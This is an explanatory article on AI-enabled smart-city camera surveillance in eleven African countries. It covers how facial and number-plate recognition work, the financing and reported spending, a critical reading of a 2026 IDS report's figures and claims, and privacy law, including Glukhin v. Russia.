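# AI surveillance, privacy and civil society in eleven African countries

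## How smart-city surveillance works and how it is sold

Eleven African governments have spent at least $2 billion on Chinese-built "smart city" surveillance, according to a March 2026 report by the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research institute, and the African Digital Rights Network (ADRN), which it convenes. The two organisations concluded that these systems violate the right to privacy and discourage protest, journalism and political opposition.

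The 11 countries are Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), which carries IDS's own announcement of the findings, describes the network as 50 activists, analysts and academics from 20 African countries. The report's editors are Tony Roberts, a digital rights researcher, and Wairagala Wakabi, director of CIPESA, a technology policy body based in Kampala.

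Smart-city surveillance, which vendors also sell as "safe city", consists of networked cameras in public places, software (often AI) that analyses their images, and a control centre where police or security officers watch the results. "Smart city" alone is a broader term. *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, also applies it to traffic management, energy-efficient buildings, water systems and health care.

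The IDS conclusion combines claims that need different kinds of evidence. A contract or an installed camera shows that a government has a system. Showing that officers used it against critics requires further evidence, such as a court file or testimony from inside the police. Whether people then changed their behaviour has to be established separately, because fear of cameras can keep someone away from a march even if the software behind them does not work. Researchers speak of a chilling effect when people give up or alter lawful activity because they fear the consequences of being observed. The concern here is mostly with civil society (activists, associations, independent journalists, human rights defenders and protest movements outside the state) and opposition parties.

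### From a face to an alert

Facial recognition software identifies a person by comparing their face in an image with stored faces. Current systems mostly follow the same steps, and *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) gives the size of the data at each one. The camera supplies a street scene as about 2 million pixel values. Detection software marks each region that looks like a face and locates five reference points on it, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. It then rotates and scales the face to put those points in standard positions, producing a picture of 12,544 pixels. A neural network converts that picture into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people.

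Face embeddings take up little storage and are quick to search. In *City Sentinel* (2026), a research design for a city camera system, each embedding takes up about 2 kilobytes, so those of 10 million people would fit into about 20 gigabytes, less than the storage of an ordinary phone. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a system for finding missing people in large crowds, searches up to 50,000 stored faces in under two thousandths of a second.

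To compare two faces, the computer measures how closely their lists agree. A common measure is cosine similarity:

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x is the list from the camera and y is a stored one. S equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. If S exceeds a threshold, the system reports a match. *City Sentinel* sets its threshold at 0.35 and *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* at 0.72. These numbers mean little outside their own systems, but within any one system a higher threshold produces fewer alerts for strangers and misses more of the people on the list. These are research systems, and the products that Huawei and Hikvision sell to African police may use other settings. But da Hora notes that the basic sequence has stayed stable while its components have improved.

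A larger collection of faces contains more chance resemblances to the face being checked. A watchlist is the set of faces (or number plates) for which a system raises an alert. London's Metropolitan Police used watchlists of about 16,800 faces in January 2026, according to the deployment log in its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). A national identity register can hold the photograph of nearly every adult. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 million chance that the faces of two different people pass the threshold for a match. A passer-by would then have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match against a watchlist of 10,000, but would match one stranger on average against a register of 10 million. Searches of large registers therefore tend to return a ranked list of candidates, from which an officer has to choose.

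The search can also happen after the person has left the camera's view. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), which tested facial recognition for British police, distinguished live recognition of passers-by, retrospective searches of images from an earlier event, and checks that an officer starts on the spot. Retrospective searches matter a good deal for protests because police can save footage of a march and try to identify people in it weeks later.

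When live recognition finds a match, the operator sees the face on a screen with a box around it and a score beside it. The alert can also include the place and time. A person then decides whether to dismiss it, look more closely or send a patrol. Policy determines what happens to all the other faces. London's police say they delete the biometric data of unmatched passers-by at once, but an operator could instead keep every face with its place and time. In ADF's *Invasive Surveillance Tech Violates Africans' Freedoms* (2026), an article in a US military magazine, the South Africa-based journalist Heidi Swart said that stored footage can yield "an accurate map of a person's movements over time".

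The sequence can also fail at the start, when the software has to detect a face. *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026) shows scenes from realistic surveillance footage, degraded by blur, noise and compression, in which a widely used face detector fails. If the software doesn't find a face, the later steps can't identify the person. The number of cameras in a city is therefore a poor guide to how many people its police can identify.

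Number-plate recognition (ANPR) is an easier task, since states design plates to be legible and give each vehicle its own. The camera photographs the vehicle, and software finds the plate, reads its characters and checks them against a list of wanted vehicles. The system can log each plate with its place and time whether or not it is on the list. A vehicle register then gives the owner's name but doesn't show who was driving. Face and vehicle data usually end up in a command centre, the room and data system that brings together camera feeds, alerts and government databases. According to CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a law firm's summary of the IDS report, the cameras send this data there in real time, tagged with their location.

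### How often an alert is right

Even a low error rate can produce mostly false alerts when few of the people passing are on the watchlist. In an invented example, cameras scan 100,000 faces in a day, including those of 50 people on the list. The system detects 90 per cent of those 50 and raises a false alert for 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. That gives 45 true alerts (50 × 0.9) and about 100 false ones (99,950 × 0.001). Only about 31 per cent of the alerts are right, so an officer who trusted them all because the system had a "99.9 per cent" success rate would be wrong about roughly two in three of the people flagged.

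The best recent systems do far better than this. Between September 2024 and September 2025, London's police scanned more than 3 million faces and recorded 10 false alerts, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). That is about 1 in 300,000, some 300 times lower than the rate in the example. At London's rate, the imaginary crowd would set off a false alert about once every three days, and more than 99 per cent of alerts would be right. That percentage still depends on how many listed people pass the cameras. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, reports that a railway police trial scanned over 330,000 faces. The false alert rate was about as low as on London's streets, but the trial's only alert was wrong.

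The London rate cannot safely be applied to Kampala or Harare, because it depends on the software, the threshold, the quality of the cameras and the faces in the crowd. The faces can make a very large difference. Quinn, in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reports a British test of software for searching police photographs in which the false positive rate was 5.5 per cent for black subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 0.04 per cent for white subjects. The test covered database searches with one product at one setting, so it is weak evidence about the particular cameras in African cities, but it shows that an accuracy figure from one population may be worthless for another. Police may also prefer the less accurate setting. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, found that British forces successfully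 lobbied to keep using a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

A facial recognition system may wrongly match a protester to someone on the watchlist. In the illustrative example, an alert is about twice as likely to be wrong as right, but the operator sees only two similar faces and a high score. If officers treat the score as an identification, they may stop, search or arrest the protester. The system's log may also record that the listed person was at the protest at that hour, and this entry can remain after the mistake is discovered.

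Of the 10 people whom London's facial recognition cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, police did not stop four and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* adds that eight of the 10 were black, a disparity that the police called statistically insignificant in so small a sample. After an earlier false match, in February 2024, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents, according to SW Londoner. Thompson could complain and take the police to court, but the IDS report found that none of its 11 countries offers adequate redress for surveillance errors or abuse, according to ADF.

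Da Hora objects to more than the technology's error rate. She argues that the software establishes only that two lists of numbers are close, but institutions treat closeness as identity, and the person identified has no way to contest it. She concludes that governments should abandon facial recognition altogether. Whether or not one accepts that conclusion, she is right that a match is a reason to check who someone is, and that it becomes dangerous when nobody checks. If the police had put protest organisers on the watchlist, perfect accuracy would only make them easier to find.

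### Cameras, phone data, spyware and social media

Governments that buy cameras often have other surveillance tools, and accounts of repression regularly attribute it to the wrong tool. Flinders University's *The Peril of Smart Cities for Queer Rights in Africa*, for example, states that the Ugandan government used Kampala's camera system "to hack the communications of opposition leaders". Street cameras cannot do this, whichever company supplied them, because reading someone's messages requires interception or spyware.

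| Tool | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras with facial recognition | That a face resembling a stored one was at a certain place and time | Calls, messages, or movements out of the cameras' range |
| Number-plate recognition | That a vehicle passed a certain point | Who was driving |
| Phone data (telephone companies' records) | Which numbers were in contact, when, and from roughly where | What people said, or who was holding the phone |
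| Interception | Calls and internet traffic as they cross a network | Content that the phone has encrypted |
| Spyware (software secretly installed on one device) | Most of what is on that device, including messages | Anything on devices it has not infected |
| Social media monitoring | Public posts and connections between accounts | Private messages, or a location that nobody has posted |

The main suppliers differ by type of surveillance. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023), which announced an earlier study of Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia, named Germany, Italy and Israel as the main exporters of phone-hacking software. American and British companies led in social media surveillance. Chinese companies dominated the market for public cameras and were displacing American and European companies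 in phone and internet surveillance.

In one case from the 2023 study, police in Malawi arrested the investigative journalist Gregory Gondwe in April 2022. By his account, they had been tracking his phone conversations and knew exactly where he was. The researchers knew of no tracking technology in police hands, but they suggested that Malawi's compulsory SIM registration, which links each phone number to a national ID, could have helped. Malawi was also the only one of the five countries to have rejected the Chinese safe-city package. An arrest at a precise location is therefore not in itself evidence of facial recognition. The police might have used phone data, a public post or an informer, and it would take an alert log, a watchlist or footage in a court file to suggest that they used cameras.

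Surveillance tools become more powerful when a government links their data. On its own, a camera at a march gives police the faces of strangers and alerts for anyone already on a watchlist. If police can also search the photographs in a national identity register, they can match a stranger's face to a name and an ID number. The SIM register links that ID number to a phone number, and the phone company's records show whom the person called and roughly where the phone has been. Police can also work in the other direction, by finding out which phones were near a square during a protest, getting the owners' names from the SIM register and looking for their faces in the footage. They can then add the people they identify either way to a watchlist.

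ADF describes command centres linked to identity registers, driving licences and telephone records, which Chinese companies call a "city brain". The technology makes such links possible, but whether a given government has connected its databases, and whether its records are accurate enough for the links to work, must be established country by country. The CSIS analysis cites the political scientist Steven Feldstein, who argues that such surveillance requires a lot of skilled labour and that most African governments lack the institutions and resources to use it reliably to subdue their populations.

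### The package and the loan

Governments usually buy these systems as packages. In *AI* (2026), an interview with CIVICUS, a global civil society alliance, Wakabi describes "end-to-end" packages that include cameras, software platforms, data analysis, training and continuing technical support. A Chinese state-linked bank often lends the money. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives the IDS researchers' example of a $250 million loan from China Eximbank, a state bank that finances Chinese exports. The loan requires the borrower to buy cameras from Hikvision and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. The money therefore goes to Chinese companies, and the African government gets a working system but has to repay the loan.

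*Safety and regulating risks* (Roberts 2023) documents in detail the case of Ghana, which is not among the 11 countries. In 2012 Ghana's government signed a $176 million contract with Huawei and Beijing Everyway Traffic & Lighting Technology for 800 cameras. A second phase in 2018 included 8,400 cameras, 50 number-plate readers at checkpoints, a larger data centre and a backup, a network to carry the video, and software to analyse it. China Eximbank provided $200 million for that phase and Barclays Bank of Ghana another $35.5 million, so the finance was not wholly Chinese.

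Chinese systems appeal to finance ministries because the loans carry favourable interest rates and the equipment is cheaper. According to the CSIS analysis, Huawei and ZTE, which benefit from Chinese subsidies, often charge 30 to 40 per cent less than Western companies. *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* (Jili, 2026) puts more weight on what the buyers want. Governments face crime, terrorism and weak policing, and cameras let them show the public that they are acting. After Al-Shabaab killed dozens of people at Nairobi's Westgate shopping mall in 2013, Kenya expanded its surveillance with a Huawei system and a concessional loan from China Eximbank. Jili, who studies Chinese technology exports at Georgetown University, rejects the idea that the equipment spreads because buyers passively accept authoritarian values. But he grants that a government may buy it for legitimate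 reasons and also use it to monitor protests.

However, when financing, construction and maintenance come as one package, there may be no open tender in which rivals compete and officials have to explain what they need. Jili argues that hurried loan arrangements in Kenya weakened competition, transparency and accountability. Wakabi adds that parliaments and the public rarely learn how the systems operate, how they store data or who has access to it, and that the buyer still depends on the vendor for maintenance and upgrades. Scrutiny can come late. *Nigeria Probes US$460M Abuja Camera Scheme* (Diarra, 2026) reports that Nigeria's House of Representatives was investigating a $460 million police camera network for the capital in November 2026.

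Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* reports that Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries in the IDS study, but CMS lists competitors from South Korea, Russia, the United Arab Emirates, Israel, France and the United States. Egypt, for instance, has adopted a safe-city package from the American company Honeywell.

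## What the March 2026 report measured and found

IDS published *Smart City Surveillance in Africa: Mapping Chinese AI Surveillance Across 11 Countries* on 12 March 2026, according to ADF Magazine. Researchers from ADRN wrote it, including Yosr Jouini, who wrote the section on Algeria. The Open Society Foundation, a major funder of human rights groups, paid for the report, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*.

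The researchers studied mainly systems that monitor public places by recognising faces or number plates, so their spending figures leave out phone interception and spyware. They took those figures from public accounts, which IDS admits were incomplete. They also searched court records for signs that camera footage had led to prosecutions, and recorded concerns about the systems in every country.

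### The money and the cameras

*Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (Ozibo, 2026) lists the report's figures for each country. The last column below is the cost divided by the number of cameras.

| Country | Reported cost | Smart cameras | Cost per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | $470 million | 10,000 | $47,000 |
| Mauritius | $456 million | 4,143 | $110,000 |
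| Kenya | $219 million | 2,000 | $110,000 |
| Zambia | $210 million | 1,600 | $131,000 |
| Uganda | $189 million | 5,000 | $38,000 |
| Senegal | $167 million | 500 | $334,000 |
| Mozambique | $147 million | 450 | $327,000 |
| Egypt | $58 million | 6,000 | $10,000 |
| Zimbabwe | $10 million | No figure | |
| Algeria | No figure | 5,000 | |
| Rwanda | No figure | 849 | |

The cameras add up to 35,542 and the costs to $1.926 billion. The cost total is slightly less than the "at least" $2 billion in IDS's announcement and clearly less than the $2.1 billion that Ozibo and ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria leads Africa in $470m AI surveillance spend* give. It fits best with what Roberts told the magazine Jeune Afrique in May, that the researchers had identified "nearly $2 billion in surveillance-related contracts".

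The report's average is also hard to reproduce. According to the passage that Ozibo quotes, the countries studied have spent an average of $240 million each. That figure certainly doesn't describe all 11 countries, because their total would then be $2.64 billion, far more than anyone has claimed. For nine countries the total would be $2.16 billion, which agrees with the higher of the two published totals, but the nine costs in the table average only $214 million. Without Zimbabwe, the average is $240 million. Either the published total includes about $200 million that is missing from the country list, or the editors averaged eight countries.

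These discrepancies are minor compared with the uncertainty about what each government's figure covers. Senegal appears to have paid over 30 times as much per camera as Egypt, and cameras do not vary that much in price. The more expensive contracts presumably also covered command centres, data networks and years of maintenance, while the Egyptian figure may cover only part of a larger programme. The ranking by cost is therefore a poor guide to how closely each government can watch its people. Nigeria spent the most, but it has well over 200 million people and fewer than one camera per 20,000 of them. Mauritius, with only about 1.3 million people, has roughly one per 300.

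"Spent" may also be the wrong word for the report's figure of $456 million for Mauritius. Kasenally, writing for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, put the estimated cost of the project at almost the same amount, $455 million, but spread over twenty years. By the report's own account, the systems in the 11 countries have been running for only five to 10 years, so Mauritius has probably not paid the full amount. AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending, records a much smaller loan for the project, $73.7 million from China Eximbank at 2 per cent interest, with no repayments due for the first seven years.

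IDS argues that the real total is "certainly higher" than $2 billion. IPS gives four reasons: surveillance spending is often secret, two countries had no figures, the accounts of the other nine were incomplete, and the study covered only 11 of Africa's 55 countries. The last reason doesn't affect the total for these 11. The others are sound, but the total may also include money that Mauritius has not yet paid. If Mauritius had paid half of its $456 million by 2026, the listed costs would come to about $1.7 billion. Unlisted Algerian spending could make up most of that difference, since Algeria has as many cameras as Uganda bought for $189 million. About $2 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the governments have committed to spend, though nobody has audited what they have paid.

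The share of this money spent on Chinese equipment is less clear. Ozibo reports that South Korean and Russian companies also supplied three of the governments each, and companies from the United Arab Emirates supplied two. The United States, Israel, France, Spain, Iran and Japan each had companies supplying one government. IDS's footnote describes the total as spending on facial recognition and car tracking, and does not limit it to Chinese products.

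Roberts has also suggested that the market across Africa could reach $10 billion. Multiplying the $2 billion by five gives the same figure, because the 11 countries are a fifth of Africa's 55. That estimate would be too high if the researchers had picked countries already known for large systems. But countries are still signing new contracts. ADF Magazine reports that Guinea signed one for $56 million on 13 March, the day after the report came out.

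### Why the 2023 total is a different kind of number

The Institute of Development Studies' *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (2023), the earlier study of five countries, arrived at a figure of more than $1 billion *a year*. The study, supported by the Omidyar Network, used only public sources: procurement notices, export licence portals, government data, company press releases, news reports, academic work and contract databases compiled by civil society groups. The researchers wanted to find out which companies, from which countries, sold which types of surveillance, and did not try to list every contract.

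Adding the two totals together would be meaningless. Nigeria and Zambia are in both studies, so some contracts would be counted twice. The 2023 figure is annual, while the 2026 figure covers everything to date. The earlier study also covered not only safe cities but internet and mobile phone interception, social media surveillance and biometric identification.

A direct comparison would be just as misleading, because the later researchers counted a narrower range of products. Spread over five to 10 years, $2 billion is $200 million to $400 million a year for 11 countries. Next to $1 billion a year for five countries, that would look like a collapse in spending.

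The two studies disagree about cost even when they cover the same project. In 2023 Roberts put Zambia's safe city at over $250 million, and the 2026 figure is $210 million. Loan records suggest how the estimates could differ. AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project* reports that Zambia also borrowed $78.6 million for the project from the British branch of Citibank in 2017. The two loans total $257 million, close to Roberts's estimate. Counting only the Chinese loan would give $178.5 million, and using the contract price might give another figure.

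Of Zambia's lenders, China Eximbank and China Development Bank belong to the Chinese state, and Citibank is American. Rest of World's *Africa pours $2 billion into controversial Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) nevertheless attributes the funding for these systems to "private Chinese banks".

### What the editors concluded

In IDS's announcement, Wakabi said without qualification that surveillance on this scale is not "legal, necessary or proportionate" to the aim of providing security. Human rights law requires any limit on privacy to have a clear basis in law, meet a real need and do no harm out of proportion to its benefit. Shinn (2026), in *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries*, summarises the report more mildly, writing that the surveillance is "often" not legal, necessary or proportionate. Shinn's version is easier to defend, because Wakabi's has to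 hold for every system in the study, from Mozambique's 450 cameras to Nigeria's 10,000.

Roberts said that unregulated surveillance "creates a chilling effect that inhibits the right to peaceful protest". This was a general claim, and IDS's announcement contains no estimate of how many people have stayed away from protests because of cameras.

The editors also wrote that "there is little evidence that the expansion of digital surveillance reduces overall crime." Roberts told Jeune Afrique that he and his colleagues had not seen any of the governments try to measure whether their systems worked. The benefit is therefore unproven, but this does not show that the cameras have failed.

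The conclusions about oversight are the easiest to check because they concern whether laws and procedures exist. According to Wakabi, none of the 11 countries has a legal framework that can balance security against human rights. CMS adds that none of them assessed the human rights risks before installing its system. Another such finding is that all 11 countries lack adequate redress.

Claims about the use of cameras against critics vary considerably in strength. IDS wrote in its announcement that opposition politicians and independent journalists are "at high risk of being tracked and targeted by the state". According to Nyabiage, the researchers said that governments "frequently" repurposed their systems to monitor and repress opponents. Wakabi told CIVICUS in April that the infrastructure is "consistently being used to monitor dissent and consolidate state control". In its later account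 of the findings, ADF Magazine wrote that governments had deployed the systems "primarily" to monitor activists and stifle the opposition.

The same thing happened with individual countries. IDS's announcement refers to a fear among critics of Zimbabwe's government that facial recognition is used to target them, whereas Wakabi told CIVICUS that the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe are using it to suppress dissent. He may have had evidence for this, but the fear alone is not enough to establish it. A survey of purchases and laws can support the wording "at high risk". "Consistently" and "primarily" would require a good record of how officers use the cameras day to day, and "primarily" would also require a comparison with their other uses.

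The editors are not neutral and don't claim to be. Wakabi runs an organisation that tries to change policy. In the CIVICUS interview he called for restrictions on facial recognition, and he asked donors and the countries that export the technology to help fund "independent monitoring and advocacy across Africa", the kind of work his own organisation does. Someone in his position has more reason to look for cases of activists being harassed than cases of police recovering stolen cars, and more reason to choose stronger wording.

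None of this makes the report's figures wrong. Anyone can check loan records and procurement notices, and in Zambia and Mauritius these show projects of roughly the reported size, though there are doubts about the exact sums. The governments and their suppliers also have an interest in the matter, and they hold the best evidence. They could publish any figures they have showing that the cameras cut crime, or any logs showing that no officer had ever searched for a protester. The editors' commitments matter most where outsiders can't check a claim, such as an anonymous account of an arrest, or where a conclusion is worded more strongly than the cases behind it support.

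### Having a system, using it and changing behaviour

A mapping study like this one can establish that a government bought a system and, from the product's specifications, what the system can do. Confirming a purchase takes some care, because not every contract leads to working cameras. Zambia's Ministry of Home Affairs cancelled its safe-city contract with ZTE in September 2013 after accusations of corruption, according to AidData, and the project revived only when new finance arrived in 2016. In the years between, a count of signed contracts would have included a Zambian system whose contract had been cancelled.

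Systems that do get built may work badly. Gagliardone (2020) examined early evidence from operating safe-city projects and found that Chinese surveillance technology's reputation for sophistication "is not matched by the actuality of its chaotic implementation". This is a reason to check whether each of the 35,542 cameras is switched on, whether its pictures are good enough for the software, and whether anyone has loaded a watchlist. Gagliardone still warned that without strong regulation the projects could limit free expression and association.

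A working surveillance system is not in itself evidence of repression. *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) describes an index that Feldstein built by a similar method, searching public sources for four types of AI surveillance: facial recognition, smart or safe cities, data-driven policing and automated social media monitoring. He found at least one type in 97 countries, 52 of them classified as democracies by V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems. In an earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Feldstein argued that owning such technology does not always lead to abuse, and that the quality of a country's governance matters most. He saw some risk everywhere, but considered autocratic and semi-autocratic governments more prone to abuse the technology than liberal democracies.

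If Feldstein is right, the same Huawei command centre could be a modest threat in one capital and a serious one in another. That is a reason to take the report's findings on law and oversight seriously, because they cover governance and a camera count does not. These findings still describe risk, not actual abuse. Abuse is easy in a country with no limits on camera searches, but only particular cases can show whether its police have abused them.

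Use alone also does not show that people have changed their behaviour. Police might identify people from footage for years without anyone noticing, so nobody would stay at home because of it. Conversely, CMS reports Jouini's view that the mere possibility of being identified deters people from taking part in public life, even where nobody can confirm that cameras led to an arrest. Her argument is plausible, but supporting it requires either accounts from people who explain why they stayed away or a comparison of protests before and after the cameras arrived.

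### Grading the evidence of use

Evidence that officers used cameras against a particular critic falls into four broad grades, from strongest to weakest. The table applies these grades to an imaginary activist whom police arrest two days after a march.

| Kind of evidence | What it might be in her case | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Official admission or court record | A police witness tells the court that street cameras identified her | Police may credit the cameras to protect an informer or hide an illegal phone tap |
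| Investigation with named sources or documents | A journalist publishes a watchlist that includes her, or a named former officer describes the search | Sources can have motives of their own, and a document may describe a plan that nobody carried out |
| Testimony of those affected | She says an officer showed her a picture of herself at the march | The picture may have come from a phone or a newspaper |
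| Inference from where cameras stand | A camera overlooks the street where she marched | The camera may have been broken, or police may have found her in another way |

An official admission has to concern the act in question. A minister who praises facial recognition at the opening of a command centre confirms that the government owns it, but not that it was used on activists. Similarly, a contract that lists facial recognition among its features is excellent evidence of what the government bought, but doesn't show whom the police looked for.

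Testimony is hard to assess because witnesses know some things far better than others. An activist who has been arrested knows what police asked and showed her. She usually doesn't know how they found her, and if she has read about the new cameras, she may assume they led police to her. Her account is stronger if people who have never met her describe the same procedure, or if she recalls a detail that only a camera could have supplied. If she skips the next march, however, few people can explain why better than she can.

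Inference from location is the weakest grade of evidence because cameras and opposition supporters are often in the same places for unrelated reasons. According to IDS's announcement, Mozambique's cameras are in areas where the political opposition is concentrated. If the opposition is strong in busy city districts, police concerned only with traffic and theft could have put cameras in the same places. The evidence of political targeting would be stronger if equally busy districts loyal to the ruling party had fewer cameras. ADF Magazine gives a similar example from the Republic of the Congo, which is not one of the 11 countries. The authorities there arrested several opposition figures, journalists and human rights activists as cameras spread through Brazzaville and Pointe-Noire, but the timing does not show that the cameras played any part in the arrests.

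The grades also depend on how open a country is. Strong evidence, such as court records and published investigations, requires courts that make police explain themselves and journalists who can print what they find. Where a government has silenced both, the worst abuses may leave no evidence beyond rumours and the positions of cameras. In a closed country, a lack of strong evidence is therefore a weaker sign that abuse is absent than it would be in a country with a free press, but this does not justify treating rumours as proof.

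## Whether the surveillance violates the right to privacy

A camera network can violate the right to privacy even if no officer uses it against a critic, because human rights law covers the collection and storage of personal information as well as its misuse. Judges first ask whether a system interferes with privacy. An interference violates the right only if it fails the test of legality, necessity and proportionality. For example, police who search a murder suspect's flat with a warrant interfere with his privacy without violating his right to it.

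### Why filming in public can interfere with privacy

Private life includes a person's dealings with other people in public places, according to the case law that the European Court of Human Rights summarised in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Watching someone on the street through a camera that doesn't record is not in itself an interference with private life, since an officer on the corner would see the same thing. The authorities interfere when they create a systematic or permanent record, particularly of someone they have identified, and storing the record is enough even if nobody looks at it later.

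The court had earlier used this reasoning to find that police interfered with the right to privacy when they tracked a car by GPS, kept data on people who joined demonstrations, and put a man's name in a database that logged his train and air journeys. A number-plate camera network collects much the same information as a GPS tracker. It does so only where it has cameras, but for every car that passes them.

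Facial recognition goes further than filming because it turns each face into data that police can match to a name or to other footage. The judgment quotes a 2020 report in which the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights wrote that protesters had traditionally had some protection against being singled out in a crowd. Ordinary police filming had already weakened this protection. Facial recognition can remove it for nearly everyone present, and it has to process every face in view to find the few on a list.

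In IDS's announcement, Wakabi said that recording, analysing and retaining people's faces in public without their consent interferes with their privacy. IPS carries the statement, which is almost word for word what the High Commissioner wrote. The statement is legally sound about interference, but it doesn't settle whether the 11 governments had sufficient justification.

### The law that binds the 11 governments

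All 11 countries are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty whose Article 17 prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. The UN committee that hears complaints under the treaty has applied this article to biometric data in one of them. In *Madhewoo v. Mauritius* (2021), a man objected to giving his fingerprints for a new identity card. The Mauritian Supreme Court had ruled that the government could store the prints on the card but not in a central database. The committee found that even storing them on the card violated Article 17, because the government had not shown that it protected them adequately. A government that stores images of faces without showing how it protects them is open to the same objection.

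The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty, has no article on privacy, although the African Union's separate charter on children does. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors compliance with the main charter, has partly filled the gap by linking privacy to free expression, which Article 9 protects. The Commission's *Declaration of principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (2019) calls them "mutually reinforcing rights". As CGLJ's *New ACHPR Declaration on Freedom of Expression & Access to Information* explains, the declaration is soft law. It guides the interpretation of Article 9 but isn't a treaty that governments have ratified. Its principle on surveillance concerns communications, so it applies more clearly to phone tapping than to street cameras, which come under the declaration's more general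 protection of privacy.

The Commission's later statements come closer to addressing cameras. In 2021 it called for a study of AI and human rights, and in 2023 it adopted a resolution on mass surveillance, though again of communications. The Commission's *Study on human and peoples’ rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that the risks of AI at public assemblies, "most notably" those of facial recognition, may outweigh the advantages. It also says facial recognition could improve road safety and deter crime. Amnesty International's *DRAFT Study on human and peoples’ rights and artificial intelligence* describes a text on which the Commission was still seeking comments, so the study should not be treated as settled African law.

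The Commission has not made cameras a priority in its dealings with governments either. Topsy-Sonoo, the Commission's special rapporteur on free expression, lists in *Intersession Report* (2026) the letters she and her colleagues sent between November 2025 and May 2026. Those to Uganda, Egypt, Algeria and Zambia were about arrests, an internet shutdown and a cancelled digital rights conference.

The African Union's Malabo Convention deals directly with personal data. It took effect in June 2023, when five of the 11 countries were parties: Mauritius, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia. It covers data processed for public security and criminal prosecution but allows other laws to define exceptions, and most police cameras are likely to fall under these exceptions.

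National law follows a similar pattern. *The peril of digital privacy and free speech in Uganda* (Basimanyane, 2025) describes the Ugandan rules. Article 27 of the constitution protects the privacy of people's bodies, homes, property and communications, and the Data Protection and Privacy Act of 2019 implements this protection. Article 43 allows limits in the public interest, but it excludes political persecution from the public interest and requires that any limit be one a free and democratic society could justify. This test is close to the international one and stricter than what many governments do in practice.

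At least 10 of the 11 countries have a data protection act, but these acts often contain exceptions that the police can use, so they may not protect people from surveillance cameras. Uganda's act lets public bodies collect personal data without consent for national security or to prevent and detect offences. Kenya's exempts processing necessary for national security or the public interest. Egypt's does not cover data held by national security authorities, including the Interior Ministry, which runs the police.

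### What courts have decided about facial recognition

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist, which held a protest banner. Police found photographs and a video of him on a public Telegram channel and identified him in less than two days, although his name did not appear in the images. They also collected footage from the stations he had passed through, and a week after the protest they arrested him in the metro. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for using an object in his protest without notifying the authorities.

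Glukhin could not prove that police had used facial recognition to find him. He said officers had told him so, but Russian law did not require them to record its use. The European Court of Human Rights accepted his account because the government did not deny it, offered no other explanation for how quickly police identified him, and had cited the decree on metro cameras as its legal basis. A cautious researcher might have treated the same facts as testimony supported by inference. Courts can be less strict when the state controls the evidence, which could help African claimants if police refuse to explain an arrest.

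The judges accepted that the police measures had some basis in Russian law, but had "strong doubts" about its quality. The law permitted the use of biometric data in connection with any judicial proceedings and set no limits on when police could use facial recognition or whom they could look for. The government had also not identified any procedure for authorising or supervising searches. The judges also noted that Glukhin had been peaceful, had not obstructed anyone and had committed only a minor offence that was not a crime. The data revealed his political opinions, which called for stronger protection. The judges held that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification and that identifying and arresting Glukhin did not meet a "pressing social need". They found violations of privacy and free expression and awarded him €9,800.

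The court expressly declined to decide whether facial recognition can be justified in general. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, concludes that the court considers the technology highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights. She reads the judgment as barring the blanket use of facial recognition to identify protesters without detailed rules and safeguards. Her reading may allow police more than the judgment does. Russia lacked such rules, but the court also held that searching for this protester was unnecessary, and better rules could hardly have changed that.

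The judgment does not bind any African government, but the African Charter allows the Commission to consider legal precedents, and national judges may find the reasoning persuasive. The judgment is most relevant to surveillance of peaceful protesters, and less relevant to a network that police use only to look for suspected murderers.

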